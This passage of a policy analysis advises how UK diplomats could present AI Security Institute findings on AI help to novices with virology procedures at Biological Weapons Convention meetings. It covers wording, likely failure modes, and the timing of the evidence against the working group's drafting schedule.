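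Novices may also get less from a model than it can provide. The Hindustan Times reported that novices with AI help scored 28% on a set of difficult virology questions, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. The models in the two tests may have differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is consistent with the difference between the institute's results and the trial's.

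The diplomat should avoid replying that the trial used old models, because the same objection would apply to the UK's own evidence. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the institute's result covers models released no later than October that year.

The third version is too long for a speech. A diplomat who has only one sentence could say that AI helped beginners write a better plan for a virology procedure, but it is still unclear how much it helps them carry one out. This leaves out the number but keeps the distinction between planning and carrying out a procedure, which the delegate would otherwise use against the UK. It is also easier than an odds ratio to interpret into the meeting's other official languages.

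### How the paper could fail

A good sentence can still fail because of what surrounds it. Officials could watch for four problems, each of which has a fairly clear sign:

- The models are out of date. The sign is that the first question from the floor is about a newer one.
- Other states can't check the claim. Delegates thank the UK and move on, or repeat the figure with "according to the United Kingdom" in front of it.
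- Delegates read the paper as an attack on one country's companies. The discussion turns from biology to regulation and trade, or a friendly government asks the UK privately to withdraw a paragraph.
- The evidence arrives after governments have fixed their positions. The chair notes the paper, and nobody proposes a change to the draft text because of it.

Biology results go out of date quickly. In its early work, the institute gave models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. By the 2027 review conference, the models behind the 4.7 figure will be well over a year old. The government has promised a second *Frontier AI Trends Report* by July 2027, which could supersede the paper between its submission and the conference. The diplomats would need to see any new uplift figure before they submitted the paper.

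A full study with people takes several weeks of testing, but the AI Security Institute estimated that it could run automated tests on a model, check them and report within one to two weeks. The UK could use such tests to add a paragraph about a current model, but it would have to present this as a supplement because the institute advises against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

The published result is already hard to check, because AISI gave neither the number of participants nor the names of the models. Some delegates may also have more general doubts about AI. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Proof of Concept Meeting on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (2024) reports that scientists at the Trieste rehearsal of such a body noted much hype about both the risks and the benefits of AI, and that models can produce errors with no indication of which answers are right. Delegates who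 share these doubts will want to see how the institute decided that a protocol was workable. A statement from outside scientists who had read the marking scheme would answer them better than a longer paper.

Leaving out the models' names should make American officials and companies less likely to take offence, but a hostile delegate could ask whether the UK had done so to protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which are supporting its AI Biosecurity Lab. The UK should mention that support in the paper before someone else does. It could also include results for models from more than one country, as the institute's researchers did when they tested American and Chinese models on rebuilding biological tools. That would make the paper look less like a complaint about American companies, although it might annoy China as well.

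The most likely failure is that the evidence arrives too late, because this has more or less happened already. The UK's statement to the BWC's 2025 annual meeting is dated 17 December. The next day, the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which includes the 4.7 figure. British diplomats may have known the result, since the institute had been sharing its work inside government, but they couldn't point other delegations to a public source.

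Such evidence has to arrive early in the drafting to shape the working group's report. Meyer, the chair, circulated a paper of possible elements in May 2025 and used the delegations' comments to write a first full text before the August session, CBW Events reported. By 27 August 2026 the draft report was in its seventh revision and ran to 33 pages, according to CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*. A paper on AI could have influenced the draft's content in the spring of 2025, but now it could at best change a few words.

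The UK still has time to prepare for the review conference. In early 2027 the institute could release the missing percentages, and British diplomats could send an informal version of the paper to allies and a few sceptical states. The scientists could then explain the study at an online briefing like UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), where delegates could question the method without taking a national position. The UK could correct any misunderstandings and submit the formal paper before the conference's preparatory meeting, while other governments were still writing their instructions.
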